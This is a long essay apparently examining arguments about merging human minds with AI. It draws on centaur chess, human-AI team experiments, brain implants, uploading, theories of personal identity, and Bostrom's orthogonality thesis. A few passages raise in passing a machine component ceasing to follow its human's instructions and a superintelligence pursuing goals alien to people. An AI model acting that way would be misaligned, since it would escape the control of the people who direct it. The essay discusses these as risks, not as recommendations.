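Seventeen years after Deep Blue's victory, the centaurs were still ahead. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the score after 18 of 29 rounds in a tournament with 30 entrants. In games against engines playing alone, the centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59. They scored about 65 per cent with White, which moves first and has a slight advantage, and 44 per cent with Black. They had played White more often, and with the colours shared equally they would have scored about 54 per cent. A private engine on very powerful hardware broke even with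 them, winning four games, losing four and drawing 22. The engines also had some human help, because their owners prepared the opening moves.

By 2017 centaurs' advantage over engines had almost gone. A player who posts as Ozymandias estimated in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* that 89 per cent of games in that year's big freestyle event were draws. In another thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias agreed that a centaur played better than an engine but called the gap between the top two players, both centaurs, and the best engines "negligible". Another entrant insisted that he still did better as a centaur, because he could consult several engines and choose an attacking move when they disagreed. These are opinions, but they come from players who would have liked their own contribution to matter.

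Alexander says that human-engine teams could beat engines for about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The period was at least 17 years, and perhaps 20. His figure is closer if we start counting in about 2005, since Kasparov still drew two matches against commercial programs in 2003. He is right that the period ended. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now chooses between engines, which used to be the human's job.

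### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to consider a move, and the international federation lets them use engines. If a person can still improve on an engine's play, they should have the best chance of doing so there.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, thinks that people could still add something in 2017. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he describes beating the Russian champion that year with a new twelfth move he had prepared before the game. The move at first seemed to lose a piece, and an engine had to search deeply to find that it won. Edwards says that engines using neural networks then changed everything. He took the world title with only two wins, one from an opponent's clerical error, and he reports that strong tournaments now often end without a win. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025)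 puts the draw rate in many tournaments at about 98 per cent.

Draws in chess are hard to interpret. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, no human or machine can improve much on a nearly perfect engine. Chess therefore shows that a human's contribution can shrink to almost nothing when there is a limit to how well a task can be done and the AI gets close to it. Medicine and scientific research may have a much higher limit, or none that anyone will reach soon.

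A correspondence chess player has several days for a move and loses nothing by reading the engine's analysis on a screen and typing a reply, so a brain implant would not help. People stopped adding much to the engines' play because the engines' judgement had become better than theirs.

In a 2018 comment reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern Branwen reached a harsher conclusion than Alexander. Gwern thought the centaur era had lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in the board game Go. One reader replied that nobody can generalise from games with fixed options and no hidden information to everything people do. Gwern answered that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had been happy to generalise from chess while it favoured human-machine teams. That is a fair complaint about Kasparov and Cowen, but the reader's objection stands, so we need evidence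 from other kinds of work.

### Experiments outside chess

Experimenters can compare a human-AI team with a person working alone, or with whichever of the person and the AI does better alone. Only the second comparison tests Alexander's premise, because a weak chess player who copies an engine's moves improves enormously while contributing nothing. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn that a study can show that AI improved people's play without showing that people and AI were better together.

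*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Teams of humans and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two partners alone. The second result depended on which partner was stronger, which matters for Alexander's argument. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* explains, teams gained 0.46 over the better partner when that was the human and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. Most of the experiments used older systems that sorted cases into categories, and the results varied widely.

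In October 2026 the same group published *AutoAnalysis*, an automated and much larger successor. Across 1,955 results, human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by 0.53. Only 171 results allowed a comparison with both the person and the AI working alone, and in those the team scored 0.35 below the better of the two. Newer AI has not made the average team better than its stronger member, although the results still vary widely.

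*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2024 experiment in which doctors worked through diagnostic cases. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it had 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors with access to it would have scored much higher by accepting its answers, so access to a stronger AI was not enough to make them use it well.

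Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined doctors and language models differently and got a more encouraging result. Software merged the lists of diagnoses that the doctors and models had produced separately for more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups beat groups of only doctors or only models because the two made different kinds of mistakes, so the doctors did add something. But the models are now old, and nobody in the study had to decide when to overrule a model.

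*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a tournament in predicting how new ventures would turn out. Combining the separate forecasts of the best human and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, brought no improvement over the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person and a model. The researchers did not test people and models working on a forecast together, which might have gone better.

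People did help in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), where they decided how much stock to order. A conventional algorithm recommended an amount, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of two alternatives, one without the language model and one without the person. The difference was statistically significant.

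These results show that people can still add something in some cases where AI is strong, but they give no reason to expect that a person will usually improve on a stronger AI. Whether the person helps depends on what happens when the two disagree.

### When to overrule the AI

Suppose that an AI answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 80 per cent correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a question the AI gets wrong is no harder than usual for the person. On average, 100 questions turn out like this:

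| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 76 | 4 |
| **Person wrong** | 19 | 1 |

The person and the AI disagree on 23 questions, and the AI is right about 19 of them. If the person overrules the AI in half of these disagreements, chosen at random, the team correctly answers 76 of the questions they agree on and, on average, 11.5 of those they disagree on. The team's accuracy is therefore 87.5 per cent, above the person's but well below the AI's.

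A person who could tell exactly when the AI was wrong would raise the team's score to 99. Real people will catch some of its mistakes and overrule some of its correct answers. Let h be the share of the 4 useful disagreements in which the person overrules the AI, and f the share of the 19 harmful ones. The team's accuracy, in per cent, is

95 + 4h − 19f.

The team beats the AI only if 4h is greater than 19f, so the person must be more than 4.75 times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. If the person catches three of the four mistakes and overrules one correct answer, the team gets 97 per cent right. That falls to 94 per cent if they catch all four but overrule five correct answers.

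For an AI with accuracy p and a person with accuracy q, the same reasoning gives the condition

h ÷ f > [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)].

The person can meet this condition while being worse at the task overall, so being outperformed does not by itself make someone useless. But the condition quickly becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the person must be about 250 times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. Even perfect judgement would then correct only 8 answers in 10,000, which may not be worth the person's time. Premise 4 is that the human part adds nothing, but in practice its contribution only has to become too small to justify including it.

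The assumption of independent errors favors the person. If people tend to get the same questions wrong as the AI, the person can catch fewer than four of its mistakes, and possibly none. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) bases its analysis on these two quantities, the correlation between the partners' errors and the partners' ability to tell when they are right.

Recent evidence suggests that people are not very good at telling when an AI is right. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether reviews were favourable and answered questions from a law-school entrance test. People and the AI were about equally accurate, and teams of the two beat both. But the teams achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the gain they could have made by using the AI's answer whenever it was right and a lone person's answer otherwise. On all 23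 questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people who did not.

### Whether a merged mind could choose better

A defender of merging might reply that all this evidence comes from teams. In a deeply integrated mind, no separate person would decide whether to believe the AI, and the whole system might be able to tell when its human part knew better.

A computer simulation gives this reply some support. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) paired a program trained to imitate strong human amateurs with an engine that had learned chess entirely by playing itself. When the two proposed different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. With evenly matched partners, the better one alone scored 0.40 against a common opponent, where 1 means winning every game. The pair scored 0.54 with a manager trained to recognise whose move to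 use, and 0.80 with a manager that could simulate the outcome of each choice.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then used stronger engines without improving the imitation human. The ordinary managers still helped when the team was slightly unequal, but not when the gap was larger. The look-ahead manager, which could see how the opponent would reply, still gained a good deal by taking the weaker partner's advice only in a few positions where it made a big difference. So a much weaker partner can still have valuable ideas, but finding them may take abilities that no real player has.

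If a system did have such good judgement, it could also choose among several AIs, so the human part would have to offer something that another AI could not. In the study of ventures, the only pairing that slightly improved on the best model added a second model, while Zöller and colleagues found that doctors helped more than further models did. It is unclear which of these results will hold for later systems, but AI developers can deliberately train models to differ from one another, which nobody can do with adult brains. Even where a person's second opinion is valuable, the person can give it through a screen, without a brain implant.

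### The living part as a negligible share

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis makes a stronger claim than Alexander. He argues that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would be insignificant (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*). The hybrid would hardly differ from an AI without a brain, so merging would be pointless.

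A brain stays about the same size while computers improve. If the two parts of a hybrid start with equal capacity and the machine's doubles every year, the brain provides about a thousandth of the total after ten years and about a millionth after twenty. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2045 imply similar proportions. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Kurzweil has made the same argument as de Garis. He favours connecting brains to computers but conceded that this would let people keep pace with AI for only "a couple of additional decades".

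This may trouble Kurzweil less than it would others who hope to merge. He regards the non-biological part as an extension of the person, so a mind that is almost all machine could still belong to a person, though whether it would be the same person is a separate question. But if a mind has to become almost all machine to keep up with AI, its success is no evidence that human brains are useful to AI.

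A brain that did only a millionth of a hybrid's computing could still matter a great deal if it set the hybrid's goals, just as a captain directs a ship while supplying almost none of the force that moves it. Musk envisions this arrangement, with his proposed third layer serving the wishes of the two older ones, and de Garis's argument about processing power does not refute him. But anyone who wants to preserve the arrangement has to explain why the machine part would keep following instructions from a brain that could no longer understand most of what the machine was doing, since a large difference in capacity does not guarantee that it would.

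Another reply comes from Sotala and Yampolskiy, who think it is possible in principle to build an artificial extension that works like the brain and gradually becomes part of it. Its owner might remain roughly human in character and keep their original values. The combined mind could then grow without the human way of thinking making up a smaller share of it.

A brain-like extension would have to compete with machines that were free to work differently. Bostrom worries that people might hand over more and more of their skills to outside modules that have no experiences, because those who did would outcompete everyone else. If the most effective extension is the least brain-like one, people who choose the brain-like version will fall behind. They may still think it worth having, as Alexander's eccentric rich people do.

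### Whether uploads could keep up

Uploading removes the slow living part. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed that people could keep up with AI by uploading, but Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he also expected AIs to arrive first and to be better competitors. He thought uploads would remain weaker unless they became radically non-human, because the human mind evolved for an environment very different from a computer. Warwick, who connected his own nerves to a robot arm, doubts that uploading would be useful for the same reasons.

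Part of the problem is that engineers design software so that they can alter it, but brains did not evolve to be altered. A programmer who wants an AI to plan further ahead can change its program and test the result. Making the same change in an upload would require finding the right adjustment among billions of simulated connections that also support everything else the person does. Uploads would have some advantage over living people, since they could try a change on a copy and discard the copy if it went wrong. Even so, Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt it would be easy to find changes that drastically improved a human mind.

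Sotala and Yampolskiy think uploads have a better chance if uploading comes before advanced AI. A research group could then upload its members and run them much faster than ordinary people, giving them extra years to work on making AI safe. Existing uploads might also find it easier to control the first advanced AIs, at least for a while. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore see uploading as a way to gain time, and do not expect it to keep human minds competitive permanently.

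### Whether merging could arrive in time

Alexander's claim that merging will come too late depends on how long humans can still add something to a stronger AI and how soon deep integration becomes possible.

Licklider tried to estimate the first of these in 1960. He cited a forecast, made for the US Air Force, that machines would not solve important military problems on their own until about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop close partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. People and computers worked together usefully for far longer than fifteen years. Chess centaurs also lasted longer than Alexander remembered, but the period was very short in Go. Little evidence therefore supports a general forecast that people will stop adding anything after ten years.

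It is just as hard to predict when deep integration will arrive, but there are reasons to expect it to be slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Working out the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747 is much easier than modifying a living bird to carry passengers while keeping it alive and healthy throughout. Similarly, building an AI from general principles may be easier than upgrading an existing mind.

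Sotala and Yampolskiy apply this comparison to uploading, and reply that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. That is a good defence of uploading, which copies a brain, but a much weaker defence of deep integration. A surgeon who joins a machine to a living brain has to add something the original never had, without damaging what is already there.

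AI already beats people at a growing range of mental tasks, while brain implants remain in small trials and handle simple signals. The 747 comparison still does not prove that AI will come first in every respect, since a difficult project can succeed if it starts early enough or attracts enough money.

### Kitamura's model

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns the race into a mathematical model. The model compares a BCI with brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue that scientists grow from stem cells, and with a combination of the two. An unaided brain has a fixed capacity H. The ability of AI grows exponentially with time t:

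A(t) = A₀ × e^(kt),

where A₀ is its ability at the start and k sets the rate of growth.

Kitamura requires that people keep giving authentic consent to what they do, and assumes that consent is authentic only if the brain itself does the thinking behind it. A person who let a machine decide whether to agree would not really be agreeing. The machine can help by exchanging information with the brain, but the brain can handle only a limited amount. A BCI can therefore raise a person's useful capacity only up to some ceiling C, however powerful the attached computer is. AI's capacity keeps growing, so it must eventually pass C.

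AI overtakes the unaided brain when A(t) equals H, and overtakes the person with a BCI when A(t) equals C. The time between these two points is

(1 ÷ k) × ln(C ÷ H).

If AI's ability doubles every year, an implant that makes people ten times as capable keeps them competitive for about 3.3 years. A thousandfold improvement keeps them competitive for about ten years, and a millionfold improvement for only about twenty, which is close to the couple of decades that Kurzweil conceded. These figures assume that the implant is ready when AI matches human ability. If it arrives later than that by more than the number of years given, its users never catch up.

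Kitamura is more hopeful about organoids. In the model, more brain tissue means more capacity for authentic consent, and there is no limit on how much tissue a person can add. But Kitamura also assumes that larger organoids put the person's identity at greater risk, and so prefers a combination in which a computer does part of the work and the organoid can be smaller.

The conclusion about organoids follows almost entirely from the assumptions. The model includes no limits from blood supply, slow nerve cells or the difficulty of connecting new tissue to old. It also assumes that the organoid is part of the brain and the computer is not. If the original brain can exchange only a limited amount of information with a computer, it should face a similar limit with a large organoid. And if a well-connected organoid can become part of the brain that consents, Kitamura needs a further argument to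 show that a well-connected machine cannot.

The model also leaves out how fast researchers develop these technologies, as Kitamura acknowledges. It can show that any fixed improvement loses to exponential growth, but not whether useful implants will arrive during the interval. AI's growth might also slow, which would lengthen the interval.

### AI that speeds up implant research

The best reply to Alexander's claim about timing is that AI could help build the implants. An AI that was very good at neuroscience might work out in a few years what would otherwise take researchers a century. Today's slow progress would then be a poor guide to when the first merger will happen.

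The same AI could also work on making better AI, and that work has fewer delays. Researchers can test a change to a program within hours or days. Neurons grafted onto the brains of mice need weeks to grow connections, and a company has to follow patients for much longer to learn whether an implant is safe. Cleverer researchers could plan better experiments and perhaps simulate some of them, but they would still have to wait for tissue to grow and heal. Faster research in general is therefore likely to favour AI over implants.

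People could deliberately try to change the order. Bostrom has proposed slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them, which Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss as differential technological progress. Governments might restrict the most capable AI and fund brain interfaces. This would be hard, because a country that held back would fear losing to one that did not. But such a policy would be compatible with Alexander's prediction, which is only about what happens by default.

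### Authority and trust

People may also keep a role in decisions for reasons other than accuracy. A patient may want a doctor who can be held responsible, and citizens may insist that a person they elected decides whether to go to war. Some questions, such as what sort of city residents want to live in, have no correct answer apart from what people decide after thinking about them. An AI could advise the residents, but the calculation with 95 and 80 per cent would not apply.

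This limits what premise 4 can show. Even if an AI outperformed people at every measurable task, they would still have choices to make and a reason to want the final say. But the reply does not help the case for merging, because a judge, minister or patient can have authority over an AI while reading its advice on paper. Deep integration could weaken that authority. People trust a judge partly because the judge can examine a recommendation from the outside and reject it, and nobody could be sure that a judge whose thoughts came partly from the AI was still doing that.

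## Whether the merged being would still be the same person

Alexander's third premise is that someone deeply integrated with an AI, whose thoughts came partly from it, might no longer be the person who went in for the operation. Together with his second premise, that an interface adds little, this creates a dilemma. Light integration would leave people intact but give them little that a phone does not, while deep integration could give them a great deal but might not leave them the same people.

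In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) illustrate what deep integration could add by imagining an economist who joins brains with a physicist. A problem in economics may be connected to one in physics in a way that only someone who knew both subjects well would notice. In conversation, the two would find the connection only if they already suspected that a long explanation was worth the trouble, whereas a single mind with both sets of knowledge could simply notice it. Merging with an AI instead of a physicist might offer the same advantage over using an AI on a screen, where the economist has to know what to ask. But if ideas from physics came to the economist unprompted, the economist's mind would already be different from what it was before the merger.

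### Replacing a brain one part at a time

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Suppose surgeons replace a hundredth of Ruth's brain each month with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old cells did. After a little over eight years, she has no living brain tissue left. Philosophers could disagree about whether she is still Ruth, even though she behaves as she always did and says she feels no different.

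On a bodily account of identity, a person lasts only as long as their living body, or at least their brain. Ruth survives the first operation, as people survive small strokes, but she has died by the last. Nobody can say in which month she died, but a defender of the account can reply that some men are bald even though the loss of no particular hair made them so.

A bodily account cannot require the brain to keep the same matter, because brains constantly replace their own. Kurzweil makes this point in a passage quoted in the philosopher Susan Schneider's book *Artificial You* (2019), in an extract published by the science magazine Nautilus. He exaggerates when he writes that neurons change all their molecules within a month, since a neuron keeps its DNA for life, but much of the rest does turn over. The account must therefore require the brain to last as a living organ that renews itself,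 and Ruth's surgeons gradually put an end to hers.

On a psychological account, a person survives as long as their memories, beliefs and character continue, with earlier mental states causing later ones. Ruth survives by this standard if chips can support a mind at all. The usual objection is that a mind could be copied. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, which Schneider discusses, the dying Jake Sullivan pays a company to scan his brain and run the copy in an android. After the scan he is still in his old body and still dying, while the android remembers his life as well as he does. If having Jake's memories and character were enough to make someone Jake, both would be Jake, but they are two people who then lead separate lives.

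Schneider considers also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The android fails this requirement, but Ruth seems to meet it because each chip goes where her neurons were and starts working as they stop. She would have a weaker claim to being the same person if the surgeons moved her thinking to a distant server.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes another way to deal with copies. On a closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Ruth survives because no other being is as closely related to her earlier self. But if someone had saved her old cells and reassembled them into a working brain, the person with that brain might have a better claim to be Ruth. Critics find it hard to accept that Ruth's survival could depend on what happened to somebody else. Chalmers leans towards a psychological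 account but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain to upload it.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of a man's brain into two different bodies, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, because they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other, so, strictly speaking, he no longer exists. Yet if only one transplant had worked, most people would say he had survived, and it is hard to see how a second success could amount to death. Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological connections, such as memories and intentions that carry forward, whether or not the later person is strictly the same one. Ruth keeps all of these connections if her chips are perfect.

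Perfect chips would also leave her no cleverer. A merger has to change how people think, and Parfit's view then has different consequences from an ordinary psychological account, because his connections come in degrees. Suppose that each year of enhancement preserves 80 per cent of the direct connections that remain between Ruth and her original self. After n years she has kept

0.8ⁿ

of them, which is about a third after 5 years and about 1 per cent after 20. On an ordinary psychological account she may still be Ruth, because every year overlaps heavily with the one before. For Parfit, very little of what mattered to her at the start is left. The 80 per cent is invented, and unenhanced people also lose touch with their early selves, since few 60-year-olds remember much about being six. But the example shows that small steps do not guarantee that much of the person will remain.

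### Whether experience would continue

Ruth's memories and character would be worth little to her if she no longer experienced anything. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argues that experience would survive the replacement of neurons by chips. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. To refute the opposing view, Chalmers starts by supposing it is true, so that a brain made entirely of chips has no qualia even though each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaced did.

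1. Between the living brain and the chip brain there is a series of brains, each with slightly more silicon than the last. They all process signals in the same way, so their owners all behave in the same way.

2. The living brain has experiences and the chip brain has none. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually.

3. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back could restore it. Experimenters could then replace that neuron piece by piece, until a few molecules made all the difference. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.

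4. If experience faded, somebody halfway along would have faint experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe and sends him to a basketball game. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise when he hears only a distant rumble. He is rational and attentive, and his brain processes signals perfectly well, but he is wrong about everything he is experiencing.

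5. Both outcomes are much harder to believe than a third, that experience does not fade at all. The chip brain therefore probably has experiences too.

The philosopher John Searle imagined the halfway stage differently. The patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain corresponds to the patient's new belief or his horror, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

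Some real patients are badly mistaken about their experience, such as people with blindness denial, who insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. A sceptic can still object that Joe's good sense is not much evidence that he is right about his experience. Anyone who thinks the chip brain talks about colours without seeing any already believes that a being can talk sensibly about experiences it doesn't have, and may expect this to be partly true of Joe. Chalmers says his argument makes one view more plausible than its rivals but is not conclusive proof.

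The argument also establishes less than a merger would require. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar cells to perform the functions consciousness requires. In that case, nobody could build Ruth's chips. Continued experience also doesn't guarantee that the same person is having it. Chalmers observes that a perfect twin would have experiences just like his, but he would still die if somebody killed him and spared the twin.

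The argument also applies only to chips that duplicate what they replace. An AI that took over Ruth's planning and did it better would change how her brain was organised. She might well still have experiences, but the comparison with Joe could not show that she would.

### Schneider's warning about suicide

In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design. It sells brain enhancements such as Human Calculator and Zen Garden. Its most ambitious product, still in trials, is Merge, which gradually improves all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. If the procedure is medically safe, should anyone buy it?

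A customer who wants to become smarter or live longer benefits only if they survive, which requires keeping their essential properties, the ones they cannot exist without. Turner and Schneider conclude that knowingly giving up an essential property would be "tantamount to suicide". Philosophers disagree about which properties are essential. If a person is their brain, Merge kills the customer at some point during the five years. If a person is a pattern of memories and traits, Merge might preserve the customer, but large changes to the pattern could still end their existence. If a person has a soul, it is unclear whether it would stay with the altered brain. If the self is an illusion, the customer has no self to lose.

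"Suicide" is a strong word for a gamble taken by a customer who sincerely expects to wake up. But Schneider's warning is justified even without proof that a merger kills people, because several serious accounts of identity imply that it might, and the shop cannot rule them out.

Schneider thinks science can make more progress on consciousness than on identity. In her chip test, a chip replaces tissue in a part of a patient's brain responsible for some aspect of experience. If the patient then reports that this aspect is gone, and behaves accordingly, the chip has failed as a substitute. Patients who have already lost an aspect of experience through injury could instead report whether a chip had restored it.

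A reported loss would be a good reason not to buy that chip, but it would not show that every chip must fail, since this one might have worked badly. A report that nothing has changed is harder to interpret because, by Chalmers's reasoning, a patient whose chip perfectly duplicated the missing tissue would say that all was well whether or not it was. The test can therefore detect bad chips, but it can confirm that a chip is good only if people cannot be as wrong about their own experience as Joe is.

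No such test is available for identity. Turner and Schneider point out that an uploaded copy would remember the customer's life and believe itself to be the customer, so asking it would not show whether it was the same person. They advise people to leave working brain tissue in place and to use AI in the brain, if at all, to supplement that tissue.

### Whether a merged person would keep their values

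A person can survive and still come to care about different things, as religious converts sometimes do. Some of the reasons people give for merging depend more on keeping their values than on remaining the same person. Vinge's hope that humanity's successors would remember their roots, for example, depends on what those successors value, and it could fail even if every one of them was the same person as before.

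Warwick, the engineer with the nerve implant, raised the possibility of "cyborg values" that differ from ordinary human ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that even fairly small changes to how the brain normally works could produce them. In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik imagine how this might feel to someone who buys one enhancement after another from 2025 onwards. By 2060, ordinary people seem intellectually disabled to this person, who has little in common with them but still supports their right to remain unenhanced. One more upgrade could weaken that commitment, and the person might see that as an improvement.

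Bostrom raises a bleaker possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), that people might hand over their skills to unconscious modules. He was thinking mainly of uploads, but the same could happen to someone whose brain is deeply integrated with AI. They might start by handing over arithmetic and lose nothing they care about. Later they might hand over writing, then planning, then judging which plans are worth pursuing. Each step would make them more productive, and those who refused would fall behind. Eventually the modules would do all the work, and nobody would be left to experience anything.

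The fading-qualia argument does not apply here, because the modules do not duplicate the parts of the mind they replace. They work differently, which is why people want them. Bostrom also feared that humour, love, literature and parenting, which were useful in the human past, might gradually disappear from a world of uploads that no longer rewarded them.

Bostrom's scenario requires that unconscious modules outperform conscious thinking at nearly everything, and that competition be strong enough to make people give up activities they enjoy. Neither condition is certain. People still play chess in their spare time although computers play it better, but Bostrom is worried about a world in which people have no spare time.

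### An extension built like the brain

The best reply to the dilemma is to join the brain gradually to something like itself. Sotala and Valpola call such an extension an exocortex, and want it to integrate with the cortex as closely as parts of the brain integrate with one another.

They think this may be feasible because most of the cortex seems to process information using variations of a single method. When experimenters redirected signals from the eyes of young animals to the area that normally handles sound, that area learned to represent what the animals saw. Even adults who receive a camera's images as touches on the tongue feel a tickle at first, and later it begins to feel like seeing.

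The exocortex would also have to share the person's attention. According to the theory Sotala and Valpola rely on, each area of the cortex has several possible things to represent at any moment, and signals from neighbouring areas help determine which one it represents. The areas therefore tend to settle on the same object, which gives the person one focus of attention. Cutting the fibres between the two halves of the brain can produce two separate streams of attention. Sotala and Valpola expect that an exocortex with enough connections to the brain would join this process, so that it and the person would share a single stream.

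As the living brain aged and its cells died, the exocortex would take over their work, until the person existed only in the exocortex. This plan deals with the accounts of identity better than Merge does. The exocortex would learn from the brain it was attached to, so its contents would come from the person's own life, which looks like ordinary development on a psychological account. On a bodily account, the person still dies when the brain does, but the exocortex does not hasten the death if it takes over only what is already failing.

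Kurzweil has a more general argument for gradual change. In the Nautilus passage, he compares himself to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream. The water is always new, but the pattern can last for years. He reasons that if people are patterns and already survive a complete change of material, they should also survive a change to a different material. The comparison works best for replacements that preserve the pattern. An enhancement that makes a person thousands of times more capable would change the pattern a great deal, however slowly it happened. The exocortex is a better answer than the stream because it addresses how the pattern would change.

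Sotala and Valpola admit that they pass over many practical details. They estimate that joining two minds would probably take at least millions of connections, more than a thousand times the number of electrodes in Neuralink's implant. Adult brains are less flexible than young ones. An adult who loses the area that handles colour may never see colour again, whereas a small child would probably recover. An exocortex would replace only the cortex, so the person would still depend on the rest of the brain until it was replaced too.

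The plan also changes what people would merge with. An exocortex is additional brain, whereas Musk and Kurzweil want to join people to AI. If its owner later connected it to an AI that worked on quite different principles, the questions about Merge would all apply again. An owner who did not connect it might remain the same person but have trouble keeping up with such an AI.

### Whether there is a safe middle

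A middle degree of integration would have to add enough to justify the operation and still leave most of the person unchanged. Sotala and Valpola's example of an economist suggests one. Suppose an implant let her recall physics as easily as economics, without having to ask for it, and left her brain tissue, character and own memories in place. She would gain something a phone cannot provide. She would also survive on both bodily and psychological accounts of identity, and would keep nearly all the connections that Parfit thought important.

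The dilemma therefore has a gap, because it holds only if benefit and danger rise together as integration deepens. The danger depends largely on what the surgeons remove and how far the person's mind changes, while the benefit depends on what the new part can do, so an addition can be useful without replacing anything. Nobody knows how to build the economist's implant, so the gap exists only in principle. Turner and Schneider also warn that a radical enough supplement might end the person even if every neuron stayed intact.

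The gap also narrows as people ask for more. Kitamura's model illustrates why. Even with Kitamura's preferred combination of computer and organoid, someone who wanted their capacity for authentic consent to keep up with AI would have to keep adding tissue, which would steadily increase the risk to their identity. They would therefore be in the safe middle only temporarily.

The model also assumes that connecting a machine to the brain poses no risk to identity, however large the machine. That is doubtful, because a machine that did most of someone's thinking could change them at least as much as extra tissue could. Correcting the assumption would make the middle even narrower. A person might survive having a second subject added to what they know, but it is much less clear that anyone could survive the millionsfold increase in intelligence that Kurzweil forecasts. Premise 3 is strongest against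 mergers of that size.

### Who would accept the risk

Doubts about survival give people a reason to refuse. They do not show that everyone will. Let L be the value of the life someone expects without merging, M the value of the merged life if it is really theirs, and q the chance that they do not survive the process. If they care only about their own future, they should accept when

(1 − q) × M > L.

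With a 20 per cent chance of not surviving, the merged life has to be worth more than 1.25 times the ordinary one to justify the risk. At 50 per cent, it has to be worth more than twice as much. A healthy person with decades ahead may well refuse those odds. Someone with a month to live has little ordinary life left to lose, so even a poor chance of surviving may be worth taking.

Schneider applies this reasoning to herself in an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*. She says she would stick to slow, biological enhancements to be safe, but if she were about to die of a brain tumour, she might make a leap of faith and try some brain chips. She adds that after hundreds of years as herself she might long for a change, and enhance herself even knowing it could end her existence.

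Buyers cannot determine q by experiment, so they will go by their own convictions and what they see around them. Turner and Schneider want a regulator such as the FDA to make sellers explain the dispute about identity, much as clinics counsel patients before a genetic test. Chalmers thinks that once people have friends and relatives who are partly uploaded and behave normally, few will seriously believe that these people have lost consciousness. Many would probably be reassured about identity as well, although normal behaviour is no evidence that someone is still the same person.

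Schneider and Mandik contrast a cautious attitude with "metaphysical daring", a willingness to bet that one's mind would survive the move from tissue to chips. Mandik argues that the daring could outnumber the cautious in the long run, because they would make many more copies of themselves as digital backups. This could happen even if the original people had not survived, since their copies would multiply just as fast.

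## Whether an advanced AI would have a reason to join with humans

People who are willing to take the risk still need an AI to merge with. While companies control their AI systems, a company that knew how could build a system that links to its customers' brains. Musk and Altman worry about a later stage, when an AI far more capable than people acts on its own. A merger would then need the AI's cooperation, and premise 5 is that joining with humans would not be the best way for it to reach its goals.

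### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a very intelligent being would not necessarily feel any kinship with the people who made it. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi.

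Bostrom allows a few exceptions to his claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He can still accept that some goals are foolish or wrong. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

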